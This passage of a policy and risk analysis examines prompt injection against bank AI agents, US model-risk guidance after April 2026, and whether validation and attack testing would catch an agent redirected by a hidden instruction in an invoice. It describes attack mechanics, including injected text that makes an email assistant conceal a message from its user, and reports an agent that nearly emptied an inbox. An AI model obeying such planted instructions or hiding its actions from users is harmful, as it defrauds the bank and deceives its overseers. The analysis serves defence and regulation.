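| JPMorganChase, agents for staff | Not stated | Not stated; bank decides case by case | Not stated | Can use outside models, including OpenAI's |

Public accounts of five of the eight agents don't specify what the agent can change, so outsiders can't estimate what it could do if manipulated. The other three are known to be able to move money or rewrite code, and all three need a person's approval. Bhavi Mehta, a consultant at Bain, likewise told Reuters that banks were keeping a human involved in critical functions.

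### Which agents read outsiders' text?

Ryt Bank's payment agent and Wells Fargo's customer service agents clearly take in text from outside the bank, and several agents that staff use probably do too. Sarthak Pattanaik, the head of BNY's AI hub, told a conference, which Mousavizadeh and Ayles covered, that the bank's payments business uses agents for lockbox processing. In a lockbox service, a bank collects the post containing payments from a company's customers and processes the cheques. Any agent that reads the letters sent with the cheques takes in text from people who aren't the bank's clients.

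Pattanaik also mentioned agents that extract information from legal documents. BNY has a separate AI tool that compares negotiated contracts with its preferred terms. The other side's lawyers may have written much of a contract, and they would benefit if the tool overlooked a clause. A false summary that an employee believed would be enough, even if the tool had no way to make payments.

BNY's code repair agent and its agents that look for unusual prices in asset servicing are less obviously exposed to outsiders. But software often includes components from other organisations, and those components contain comments in ordinary language. A bank would have to trace every source of text the agent reads before it could call the agent purely internal.

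### JPMorganChase's approach to securing agents

JPMorganChase describes the threat more directly in *Securing the next generation of AI agents*, a post from March 2026. The post borrows a security term, the "lethal trifecta", for an agent that processes untrusted inputs, can access sensitive data and has authority to act externally. The bank recommends continuous enforcement and oversight for agents with all three features, and lighter controls for confined agents that can only read. The invoice agent has all three features because it reads strangers' invoices, has access to supplier records and can prepare payments.

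The bank sorts the threats into software, identity and data. Under software, it warns that an agent can cause harm by combining actions even if it has permission for each one. The invoice agent, for example, has permission to open an email, update a supplier's record and prepare a payment. Software that checked these actions one at a time would allow all three, and the criminal would get the money.

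Agents pose an identity problem because they act with authority delegated by people or other systems. If other agents trust a compromised agent, the damage can spread. On data, JPMorganChase explains that inputs can influence an agent's behaviour as well as its output, and warns that agents can be manipulated through external content, persistent context and memory. This is indirect prompt injection, although the post doesn't use the term.

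Its main recommendation is that controls should operate when an agent acts, in addition to developers' checks beforehand. Banks should set clear limits on what each agent may do and which services it may contact. They should keep complete records that reveal any tampering, link each action to an accountable identity, and be able to stop an agent that behaves unexpectedly. These controls could still work after the model had followed a planted instruction.

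The bank also wants data to carry labels that describe what it is, how sensitive it is and how it may be used. Software would enforce the labels wherever the data went, and suppliers would have to meet the same standard. Labels could stop an agent from emailing a confidential file to a stranger. They are harder to apply to a language model's output, because the software can't tell which passage of the input led to a request. A cautious bank could treat everything the model produces as untrusted once the model has read an outsider's text. That would stop the invoice attack, because the agent could no longer update supplier records.

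JPMorganChase doesn't disclose which of its own agents have the trifecta, when a person must approve their actions or how they performed in attack tests. The post is therefore good evidence that the bank's security staff understand the threat, but much weaker evidence of how well they have contained it. JPMorganChase's *Chief Operating Officer Letter 2025* gave shareholders less detail, saying that security must evolve and scale alongside agents.

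### What banks tell investors

Large US banks must publish an annual report, Form 10-K, that lists their risk factors. In its report for 2025, JPMorganChase gave AI its own risk factor for the first time, according to WatersTechnology's *AI won’t stay in its risk category*.

In that risk factor, JPMorganChase warned of greater exposure to "cyber attacks, system manipulation, or data loss" if AI systems, particularly agentic ones, lack appropriate safeguards to prevent them from reaching sensitive data and taking actions. The wording is broad enough to cover a redirected agent, but the bank doesn't tell investors that the attack could arrive in an invoice. It also lists inaccurate or biased output and criminals' use of AI to deceive people. In a separate risk factor on competition, it warns that third parties could breach or infiltrate new technologies such as generative AI.

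The risk factor for models in the same report doesn't include manipulation. JPMorganChase listed wrong data, faulty formulas, biases, reviews that miss flaws, and historical trends that may not continue, which are close to the concerns of the 2011 guidance on model risk. The bank put models under operational risk and AI under strategic risk, along with competition and climate change. These headings suggest that the bank doesn't think of manipulation as an ordinary model problem. But lawyers write risk factors to warn investors, so the headings don't show which of the bank's teams would handle an attack on an agent.

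BNY likewise attributes its models' failures to flawed assumptions, inaccurate data, poor design and changing markets. For models that use AI, it adds bias and the difficulty of seeing how they produce their outputs, but neither list includes an attacker who writes the input.

In its separate risk factor on AI, BNY said it may be unable to control how, or how often, suppliers update their models. An update could make an agent easier or harder to redirect even if the bank changes nothing. BNY also warned that it may be unable to protect the "integrity" of data it puts into other companies' AI tools. In context, this warning is about how those companies keep, reuse or mix the data, not about planted instructions.

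In the cybersecurity section of its report for 2024, Goldman Sachs (2025) told investors that new AI technologies may make cyber attacks more frequent and more severe. This warning is about attackers' use of AI, and it came about a year before news of Goldman's work with Anthropic on accounting and client vetting.

### Why there are few public cases

One news search on banks' agents and prompt injection found no confirmed case of an outsider manipulating a bank's own agent, but it could have missed one. It did find reports about customers' agents, such as Mills (2026) in *Scoop* on unvetted agents that access US bank accounts.

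The nearest case in Mousavizadeh and Ayles involves the consulting firm McKinsey. A cybersecurity firm's AI agent attacked McKinsey's internal AI platform through a weakness and gained full read and write access to its production database. They also mention an agent at Meta that was told to tidy up a researcher's inbox and nearly emptied it because it took the instruction too literally. No attacker was involved in that case.

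The lack of public cases is weak evidence that banks' agents are safe, partly because a successful attack may be hard to recognise. A manipulated agent uses its own login and permitted tools. If the invoice agent paid a criminal, the bank would find an altered supplier record and an approved payment, much as it would if a clerk had fallen for a false invoice. Investigators would have to recover the exact text the model had read to tell the two cases apart. JPMorganChase warns, about cyber attacks in general, that it may not detect one for an extended period.

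A bank that did discover the cause might have little reason to publish it. The loss could be too small to matter to investors, and the details could help other attackers. Examiners might learn the cause, but examination results are confidential.

If ten such attacks had succeeded, and each had a 10% chance of being both recognised and made public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be about 35%. The 10% is only an illustration, but the true figure would have to be much higher for the lack of public reports to be reassuring.

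Attackers have also had limited opportunity. Most banks' agents are recent, fewer than half of those Evident counted were in full production, and some of the most powerful need a person's approval. The record may reflect how little banks have let agents do, and it could change as they remove those limits. The record is better evidence that nobody has used an agent to steal a very large sum, because a bank would struggle to hide a loss that large.

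## Do the US model risk rules apply to language model agents?

Since 17 April 2026, the US guidance on model risk has not applied to language model agents. Whether it applied before then depended on how a bank read one phrase in the 2011 definition of a model.

### Whether SR 11-7 covered agents

Under SR 11-7, a model's output had to be a quantitative estimate. The invoice agent outputs text to request that a tool be run. That text can include numbers, such as a payment amount, but the agent copies the amount from the invoice rather than estimating it. On this reading, SR 11-7 did not cover the agent, because the agencies left the more qualitative tools outside the guidance in 2011.

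The opposite reading is that the rules do apply, because a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software chooses the text from these quantitative estimates. This argument covers too much, since a bank that accepted it would also have to validate a tool that corrects the grammar in emails.

A more practical test is what the agent does. *The Diligence Wall*, a newsletter commentary on Anthropic's finance agents, notes that banks have validated their anti-money-laundering models under SR 11-7 for over a decade. These models help a bank decide which transactions to report to the authorities as suspicious. According to the commentary, an agent that does the same work fits the definition of a model better than one that fills in a research template.

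That seems right for an agent that takes over a model's job, but the invoice agent takes over a clerk's. Oddly, the job test would therefore have classified an agent that rated transactions for suspicion as a model, but not an agent that could change where the bank's money goes.

Little public evidence shows how banks settled the question. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks were "relying on existing risk-management frameworks" for AI (Quartz, 2026). *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026), published four days before the agencies replaced SR 11-7, described banks racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots. Model risk teams were evidently thinking about language models, but they don't seem to have had a settled method. The agencies excluded agents by name, which is some evidence that they thought at least a few agents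 met the old definition.

### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC all issued the new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. In its bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew the model risk booklet from its examiners' handbook.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | The same, but the method must be "complex"; simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules don't count |
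| Which banks | All, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with over $30 billion of assets |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Tools outside the definition | "A rigorous control process" for more qualitative tools | Whatever controls the bank's own risk management calls for |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

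The output still has to be a quantitative estimate. That requirement would have prolonged the old argument about whether the rules cover agents, but the agencies settled it in a footnote.

A bank below the $30 billion threshold may still find the guidance relevant if it uses many complex models or does business that is unusual for a community bank. The threshold makes no difference for agents, because the guidance excludes them at banks of every size.

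The agencies also wrote that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not. The extra word probably changes little, because all three agencies warn in footnote 1 of the guidance that they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk.

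Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance, and in it the agencies describe both as "novel and rapidly evolving". They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for any tool the guidance doesn't cover. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores payments for fraud.

The agencies didn't define "generative" or "agentic", and the guidance can cover one part of a system but not another. For example, a fraud model might score each payment, and an agent might read the score and related emails to decide whether to hold the payment. The guidance covers the fraud model but not the agent. Validators could therefore confirm that the scores are accurate without testing the agent, even though an attacker's email might persuade it to release a payment that the model scored as likely fraud.

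How much the agencies relaxed their expectations of a bank in April depends on how the bank had read the old definition of a model. If it had treated its agents as models, the agencies no longer ask it to validate them, review them every year or subject them to effective challenge. If it had treated them as qualitative tools, the agencies used to ask for "a rigorous control process" and now let the bank choose its own controls.

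### What examiners can still enforce

Suppose the agent follows the hidden instruction in the criminal's invoice and changes the cleaning company's account number, but an employee phones the company before the payment goes out and discovers the change. Nobody loses money, but the bank has learned that a stranger can edit its supplier records by sending an email. Could an examiner make the bank fix this weakness?

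To find an unsafe or unsound practice, the examiner must first show that the bank departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. In the preamble to the August 2026 rule, the OCC and the FDIC declined to list those standards and left them to examiners' judgement. They agreed with commenters that a bank doesn't have to follow best practice. An examiner could fairly object that the bank lets the same agent read mail from strangers and edit supplier records, since companies have long split such duties between different employees. Objecting to the bank's choice of model, system prompt or attack tests would be harder, because no federal guidance describes good practice for these.

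The examiner must also show that material harm is likely. The agencies explained that harm has to be more than possible, but they set no percentage or time limit. They use "harm" to mean financial losses or other damage to the bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. If a bank earns $5 billion a year, a stolen payment of $2 million costs it 0.04% of that, and an attempt that an employee catches costs it almost nothing.

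The preamble does cover cybersecurity weaknesses. Examiners are to consider how severe and how likely the harm is, and whether other controls make up for the weakness. The agencies gave unsupported operating systems and poor software patching as examples that controls elsewhere may not readily offset. Prompt injection is different, because controls outside the model can limit the damage even when the model fails. In the example, the phone call limited the damage, and the examiner would have to count it in the bank's favour. This is a sensible way to judge the danger to the bank, but it doesn't let the examiner insist that the bank remove the agent's permission to edit supplier records.

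The test is stricter for larger, more complex or otherwise riskier banks. The threshold for material harm is lower, and examiners may look at the effect on one business line instead of the whole bank. They may also consider several practices together. Examiners would find it much easier to criticise a bank with hundreds of similarly exposed agents in its payments business than a bank with one.

A matter requiring attention has a lower bar for harm. Examiners may consider foreseeable conditions, which the agencies said need not be the most likely ones. Their example was the rise in interest rates in 2022, which they think examiners could have used to challenge vulnerable banks before Silicon Valley Bank failed. An examiner could similarly argue that attackers will eventually target a bank's agents. The argument might well succeed for an agent that could release very large payments without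 approval. It would probably fail for the invoice agent, as long as employees keep making the phone calls.

Examiners can also issue a matter requiring attention for an actual violation of a banking law, even if it didn't harm the bank's finances. The agencies intend to do this for violations that are systemic, involve insiders, call for more than minimal compensation, or have more than a minimal effect on the bank's finances, records or customers. Suppose the hidden instruction had made the agent send payments to several people under US sanctions. The bank could have broken the law even if it later recovered all the money.

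This route also has gaps. An examiner can use it only after a violation has happened, not when they foresee one. At banks with more than $10 billion of assets, the OCC and the FDIC will not use it for breaches of federal consumer financial law. In the example of the caught invoice, the bank doesn't appear to have broken any law.

The general safety and soundness standards come closer to covering these agents. For national banks, they are in Appendix A to Part 30 of the OCC's regulations, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC have equivalents. The standards call for internal controls that suit the nature and risk of a bank's activities, including effective risk assessment and adequate procedures to safeguard assets. Appendix B covers the security of customers' information. Both appendices apply whether or not an agent counts as a model, and whether or not anyone has lost money. Letting an agent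 take instructions from strangers looks like a failure of internal control under an ordinary reading of the standards.

Enforcing these standards is less direct. In the August preamble, the agencies wrote that falling short of such guidelines is not a violation of law, so it can't by itself support a matter requiring attention. Under a separate statute, however, an agency can require a bank that misses the standards to submit a plan to meet them. If the bank fails to submit an acceptable plan or to carry it out, the agency can issue an order. This is the clearest way to compel a fix in the no-loss case. It is uncertain whether an agency would use it, because the agencies also tell examiners in the preamble to prioritize material financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation.

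The most likely outcome is a non-binding supervisory observation, which the bank doesn't have to present to its board. Examiners can't monitor whether the bank acts on it, and can't turn it into a matter requiring attention just because the bank ignored it. They can still consider the underlying weakness when they rate the bank, which gives management some reason to address it.

The OCC expects to issue fewer matters requiring attention under the new rule, and expects this to save banks more than $100 million a year. It acknowledged that a narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks but thought this unlikely. Prompt injection is a hard case for that judgement because tests reveal the weakness well before it affects a bank's finances.

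### The promised request for information

The only reason the agencies gave for the exclusion was that the technology is new and changing quickly. On the same day, they promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI.

In June, The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) still described the request as planned. A search in early December found no sign that the agencies had issued it, so its exact questions do not appear to be public. In her May speech, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, Bowman asked which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI, and how the agencies' expectations on third-party risk should apply to AI tools that banks buy from vendors. Both questions seem likely to appear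 in the request.

The agencies use a request for information to collect views before deciding whether to act, and the request itself imposes no rules. In March 2021, five federal agencies asked financial institutions how they used AI, how they governed and controlled it and what difficulties they had, according to RegReport's *Agencies’ RFI asks how financial institutions use AI for fraud prevention* (2021). More than five years later, three of the five were preparing another request.

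New guidance might therefore not come soon. The August rule took ten months from proposal to final text, and a request for information normally comes before a proposal. The agencies could issue guidance faster, because they don't have to consult the public on it.

The Financial Express reported that bank examiners were already asking about AI in routine examinations. In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) described regulators' growing efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with them. The OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI in November, but it contains no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

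### Was the exclusion a mistake?

Supporters of the exclusion can point to how badly the old guidance fits agents. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group at the London School of Economics, published a detailed argument that generative AI differs from earlier banking technology, including machine learning, partly because people can instruct it in ordinary language, it can carry out actions and it may behave in ways nobody designed. The paper recommends that supervisors pay more attention to outcomes than to processes. A bank that put its agents through a process designed for credit models might produce extensive documentation and still overestimate how safe the agents are.

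A second argument for waiting is that the technology is changing quickly. Reported attack success rates for Anthropic's models fell sharply between late 2025 and July 2026. If the agencies had written detailed rules around the older figures, they would soon have had to revise them, but they left their last guidance on models in place for 15 years.

Caution also carries risk. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes SR 11-7 as a defence against bad models and SR 26-2 as recognition of "the risk of not using models". An agent that reads every invoice closely might catch forgeries that a tired clerk would miss. Bowman similarly wants guidance that doesn't make it harder for banks to adopt new technology.

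These are good reasons not to write a detailed standard, but they don't explain why the agencies excluded agents from even the most general principles. Effective challenge is as useful for an agent as for a credit model, and it doesn't go out of date when a new language model comes out. The agencies could have kept effective challenge for agents and left out back-testing.

Even a banking trade group, the Consumer Bankers Association, called many of the old model risk principles "a good starting point" in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*. It accepted that banks may find it harder to test every scenario before they deploy an AI system. To compensate, it suggested more continuous monitoring and "real-time circuit breakers", which would presumably halt a system when something goes wrong.

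Critics of the exclusion object that it leaves banks without a standard. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* says the guidance leaves bankers to sort out many concerns about AI, especially agents. The exclusion's effect on enforcement is a more serious problem. An examiner who alleges an unsafe or unsound practice needs a generally accepted standard to compare it with. If every bank invents its own controls for agents, such a standard will be slow to emerge, and the exclusion will have weakened the enforcement backstop that the agencies kept in footnote 1.

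A bank that tests its agents thoroughly has to compete with banks that don't. A community bank that rents its agent from a supplier may not employ anyone who could design controls for it.

The publicly known bank agents with the most power currently need a person's approval before they act. But Quartz reported that JPMorganChase planned to deploy agents later in 2026 that could work for hours without human intervention. Banks could stop requiring human approval before any standard exists for what should replace it.

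Some politicians share the critics' view. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies (Pape 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee cited the risks from AI in urging regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

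Others think that banks' existing duties are enough. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in a September article, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025) told the White House's science office a year earlier that the existing federal framework was "well-positioned to accommodate AI".

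Banks' existing duties support this position. A bank has to control who can change its records, whether the change comes from a clerk or an agent. It also has to obey sanctions law and protect customers' data whatever technology it uses. These duties don't need rewriting for each new technology, and they apply even to an agent that nobody would call a model. State supervisors, who oversee about 79% of US banks, have also published questions and risk tiers that their examiners may use for AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

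Existing duties cover most of the harm a redirected agent could do, but the weakness of this position is that a federal examiner who found the vulnerability before it caused a loss could probably do no more than make an observation. The Consumer Bankers Association also stressed in its own letter that banks and examiners need a clear and consistent understanding of what regulators expect, including for AI from outside suppliers, and footnote 3 doesn't provide one.

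On balance, the critics are right that something is missing, but deleting footnote 3 would achieve less than they might hope. SR 26-2 isn't enforceable even for the models it covers. If the agencies extended it to agents, banks and examiners would gain a shared description of good practice, which could in time become a generally accepted standard. But examiners would still have to show material harm before they could demand a change. The August rule imposes that requirement, so the senator's proposal would do more to help examiners act early than any change to the definition of a model.

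### Keeping the old principles anyway

Since April, commentators have advised many banks to keep applying the principles of SR 11-7 to their agents. *The Diligence Wall* gives a commercial reason. It describes the exclusion as temporary and predicts that banks that prepare for an equivalent future standard will have less work to redo. It also suggests that banks will have to validate their agents again once the request for information arrives, which goes too far because such a request doesn't require banks to do anything. But it is reasonable to expect some standard eventually, and a bank that already has records of its agents and their tests would find it easier to comply.

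The old principles would do some good before then. An inventory would show the bank which of its agents read outsiders' text and which can change records or move money. BNY, whose employees build their own agents, could hardly manage the risk without one. Ongoing monitoring might reveal that an agent was changing supplier records more often than usual. A reviewer with real authority could ask why an agent that reads strangers' invoices has permission to edit supplier records. If the bank then removed that permission, the attack in the example would fail whatever the model did.

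Whether the reviewer asks that question depends heavily on their background. Model risk teams tend to hire people with statistical training, and the 2011 guidance directs them towards data, assumptions and accuracy. Little in it would prompt them to find out who can send email to the agent. A bank would get much more from the same principles if it brought in security specialists and let them attack the agent.

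The banks most likely to follow this advice were already careful. A bank in a hurry to deploy an agent can skip the review without departing from SR 26-2.

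## Would model validation find the weakness if it were applied?

If a bank put its invoice agent through full model validation despite the exclusion in SR 26-2, a reviewer could find the weakness before any testing by asking who can write the text that the agent reads. The tests that usually follow are less likely to find it, because they measure performance on typical inputs, which an attacker doesn't send.

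### What each part of validation would catch

A review of conceptual soundness would start by identifying the assumption behind the invoice agent's design, that the language model will treat an invoice's text as data and never as instructions. Nothing in the way language models work guarantees this, so a reviewer who wrote the assumption down and asked for evidence would find the weakness without running a test.

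The usual validation techniques would not lead the reviewer to this weakness. In sensitivity analysis, for example, validators might raise an invoice from $4,000 to $4,100 or change its date, and the agent would probably handle both changes correctly. Adjusting amounts and dates would never produce a hidden sentence about account numbers, which is the kind of input that could manipulate the agent.

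The Federal Reserve and its partner agencies suggest comparing a model with other models when its theory is hard to assess. But two language models can agree because both followed the same planted instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which some attack strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of 41 test scenarios.

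For outcomes analysis, the bank could run the agent on 10,000 of last year's invoices and compare each payment with the one its clerks made. If 20 were wrong, the error rate would be 0.2%, and the bank might reasonably conclude that the agent was as good as the clerks.

Outcomes analysis estimates the bank's average loss when the agent reads the invoices the bank normally receives. An attacker looks for the invoice that would cause the largest loss, among all the invoices anyone could write. The average loss can be close to zero even when the largest possible loss is a very large payment to a thief. Testing the agent on more of last year's invoices would make the estimate of the average more precise, but it would reveal nothing about the largest possible loss.

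Ongoing monitoring would help against a clumsy attacker who submitted hundreds of variants of one invoice, because it would show many odd files and refused requests. A single successful theft would be much harder to notice. If the agent already makes 20 errors in 10,000 invoices a month, one theft raises the error rate from 0.20% to 0.21%. The rate at which staff override the agent wouldn't change, since the approver would see nothing wrong. A count of changes to supplier accounts would be more useful, but probably only a bank that already had this attack in mind would keep one.

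### What a clean test proves

The bank could add attacks to its tests. It would then need to know how many failed attacks are enough.

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds and n the number of attempts. If the attempts are independent, all of them fail with probability (1-p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1-(1-p)^n.

The most resistant of the 13 models in the competition was Claude Opus 4.5, with an attack success rate of 0.5%. A credit model that was wrong about only 0.5% of borrowers would be superb, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts at that success rate has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, and sending 1,000 emails costs very little. Real attackers may succeed less often, because the competition let participants see the agent's conversation and told them which action to aim for.

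Suppose the bank's testers make 300 independent attempts to manipulate the agent and all of them fail. If the true success rate were 1%, they would see this result about 5% of the time (0.99^300 is roughly 0.05), so the test can't rule out a rate of about 1% at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for the same problem to surgeons who haven't yet seen a particular complication. After n operations without one, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/n.

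If each attack has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 1%, the bank would need to run about 30,000 tests without a single successful attack.

The tests must also differ from one another. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) applies this arithmetic to AI tools for validators and treats variants of one case as a cluster instead of as separate tests. On that basis, even if 12 independent families of cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%. If the bank's 300 attacks were 12 basic ideas with 25 rewordings each, the upper limit could be much nearer to 22% than to 1%.

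### When the attacker learns

The formula holds only if p is the same for every attempt and every target. An attacker who studies each failure and rewrites the text will raise p, so the formula understates their chances. If p differs between targets, the formula overstates them. For example, if attacks succeed 1% of the time on half of an agent's tasks and never on the other half, the average p is 0.5%. With 1,000 attempts on each task, the formula predicts at least one success on 99% of tasks. The true figure is about 50%, because attacks on the other half always fail.

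Both effects appear in an experiment in *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a large collection of web pages that contain prompt injections. The researchers attacked seven agents on 1,024 tasks each. They began with the original injection, which in most of the collection came from a live website. If it failed, language models reviewed what the agent had done and rewrote the attack, for up to 64 attempts in total. The third column below shows the result of applying the formula to the success rate of the original injections.

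| Agent's model | Original injection | Formula's prediction for 64 attempts | Observed within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 32% | 95% |

The formula's estimates were too low for six of the seven models, and far too low for three of them. The estimate was too high for Sonnet 5, probably because many tasks resisted every rewrite. Sonnet 5 was about four times as easy to attack as GPT-5.5 with the original injections, but about half as easy after they were rewritten. A bank that relied on a collection of known attacks would therefore have picked GPT-5.5, the model more vulnerable to rewritten attacks.

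These totals include attacks that only changed the agent's answer. Attacks that had to change something in the system, which are closer to the invoice example, succeeded on 7.9% of tasks for Sonnet 5 and 28.5% for GPT-5.5.

The attacker's skill matters as much as their persistence. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues used 16 AI agents as the attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 report from Google DeepMind. The agents worked in pairs, posted notes for one another and could see the best attacks so far. In each of 100 scenarios, they tried to make a target model call a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request.

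When the attacking agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models, the newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 150 attempts in each of the 100 scenarios. The surgeons' rule puts the upper limit on the share of scenarios these attackers could break at about 3%. When the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they broke 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within the full 320.

The 3% limit was calculated correctly, but it applied only to the attackers in the test and would have misled a bank that faced a better attacker. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, and the tool calls they tried to trigger were harmless, which may have made them easier to trigger than a theft. Even so, a bank's test result can go out of date when attackers get a better model, without any change to the bank's agent.

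### Changes after approval

The agent is likely to change as well. Against the same strong attacker, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted 150 attempts in 3% of scenarios, and its successor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, did so in 31%. That update improved resistance, but the bank would have to repeat its attack tests after the next one to know whether it did too.

The agencies accept in SR 26-2 that the timing of validation should depend partly on how often and how much a model changes. This is sensible, but the bank has to know about the change. Narayanan and Nagaraj point out that a supplier can replace the underlying model without triggering any step in the bank's change control.

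The bank's developers can cause the same problem. Suppose validators approved the invoice agent when it could only read invoices and look up orders, and the developers later let it edit supplier records. Its accuracy on the old tests would stay the same, but an attacker who manipulated it could now steal a payment. The agencies recommend considering further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original use. That would cover the new tool, but only if someone told the validators about it.

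Even the layout of the text can affect a model's behavior. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, told a language model that the user disliked a particular album and then asked for the best album ever. When the two messages were separate, the model sometimes named that album. It never did so in 300 runs when the researchers put both messages in one prompt or put the dislike in an uploaded file. A developer who tidies up an agent's prompt may therefore change how well the agent follows its restrictions.

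### Why materiality points the wrong way

Banks can't validate every model equally thoroughly, so they rank models by materiality. In SR 26-2, materiality combines a model's exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which can be measured by portfolio size, for example. The agencies consider a model's purpose more serious if the model helps to meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk. If a bank deems a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it and watch for changes.

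The invoice agent handles $20 million of bills a year. A model that estimates losses on $50 billion of mortgages and writes its estimate in a report scores higher on both exposure and purpose. For ordinary errors this ranking is right, because a small bias in the mortgage model could cost far more than a few mistaken invoices.

The order is wrong for attacks. Anyone with the right email address can write to the invoice agent, which can edit supplier records. The mortgage model has no tools, and a stranger can't easily write to its inputs. If the agent's permissions cover every supplier, the loss could exceed the $20 million, because an altered record could also redirect payments that other staff prepare.

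Nagaraj and Lee propose a measure that fits agents better. They adapt the standard formula for expected credit losses, defining expected harm as the probability of a harmful action times its severity times its "blast radius", or how far the damage reaches. But they note that in a deliberate attack, the attacker chooses all three. A bank that estimated the probability from normal use would therefore badly underestimate the expected harm. They also argue that detection can't replace prevention when harm is irreversible, assuming that no review can stop the action in time. For the invoice agent, prevention could mean removing its permission to edit records.

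A bank could measure exposure by permissions, as the largest sum that each agent could move, or help to move, if an attacker controlled it. This measure is compatible with SR 26-2, which counts a model's business impact as part of exposure, but a bank would not arrive at it from the agencies' own example.

### Outcomes that nobody records

Back-testing a credit model works because defaults are hard to miss. Some attacks on agents would also be noticed. In the invoice example, the cleaning company would eventually complain that it hadn't been paid. But a leaked mailbox or a softened summary of a client's documents might not lead to any complaint.

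Attackers can try to hide an attack from the user. In most scenarios of the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts. In one scenario, the injected text told an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. The user saw an ordinary list of emails. Most systems keep a log of each tool the agent used, but the logs are usually too long for people to check properly.

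A bank that built its back-test from known errors would count these cases as correct. The measured error rate would be too low, especially for the agents whose attackers hid their work best.

Other people's records can fill part of the gap. Of the 38,675 attacked pages in BrowseSafe++, 32,187 contain injections that a working browser agent encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. But an archive contains attacks written for other systems, and the rewriting experiment showed how much it can understate the danger.

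### What validation already offers

Validation can still contribute something. In SR 26-2, the agencies warn that even a sound and accurate model can be high risk if the bank misuses it. They suggest limiting a model's use when a bank needs it before validation is complete. They expect banks to understand the design and performance of products they buy, even when the vendor withholds the code. They also ask banks to consider risks that several models share, such as a common method. A bank with hundreds of agents on one language model has this kind of shared risk.

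Effective challenge is more useful still, because it can lead to limits on the agent, which reduce the risk much more reliably than rewording the system prompt. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one theft. If employees phone the supplier about every changed account and catch 95% of the false ones, that chance falls to about 5%. The attacker can't raise it again by rewording the hidden text, because the employee who calls never reads that text.

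Attack tests could also become a normal part of validation. Banks already stress test other models, so validators are familiar with deliberately harsh conditions. Validators would have to record what the attacker knew, how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could revise the text and what counted as success, because a success rate means very little without these details.

The tests should also run the agent on its real work, because a model can recognize an attack when asked about it and still follow it during a task. Chen and colleagues found that in 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection, the same model had identified the page as an attack when asked separately. Asking a model whether some text contains an attack is easier than running the agent, but the results can mislead.

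With these additions, validation would probably find the weakness in the invoice agent, mostly through the design review and the attackers. The statistical comparison with past outcomes, which takes up much of a validator's time on a credit model, would contribute little.

### Proposals to adapt validation

Several recent proposals would keep the statistical core of model validation and extend it to language models. In October, Garcia-Lorite and Merino suggested treating each response as a random draw. Validators would run the same task many times, record how often each answer appears, then change the prompt and measure how much those frequencies change. One of their measures is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in each answer's probability. It is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if no answer appears both before and after the prompt change.

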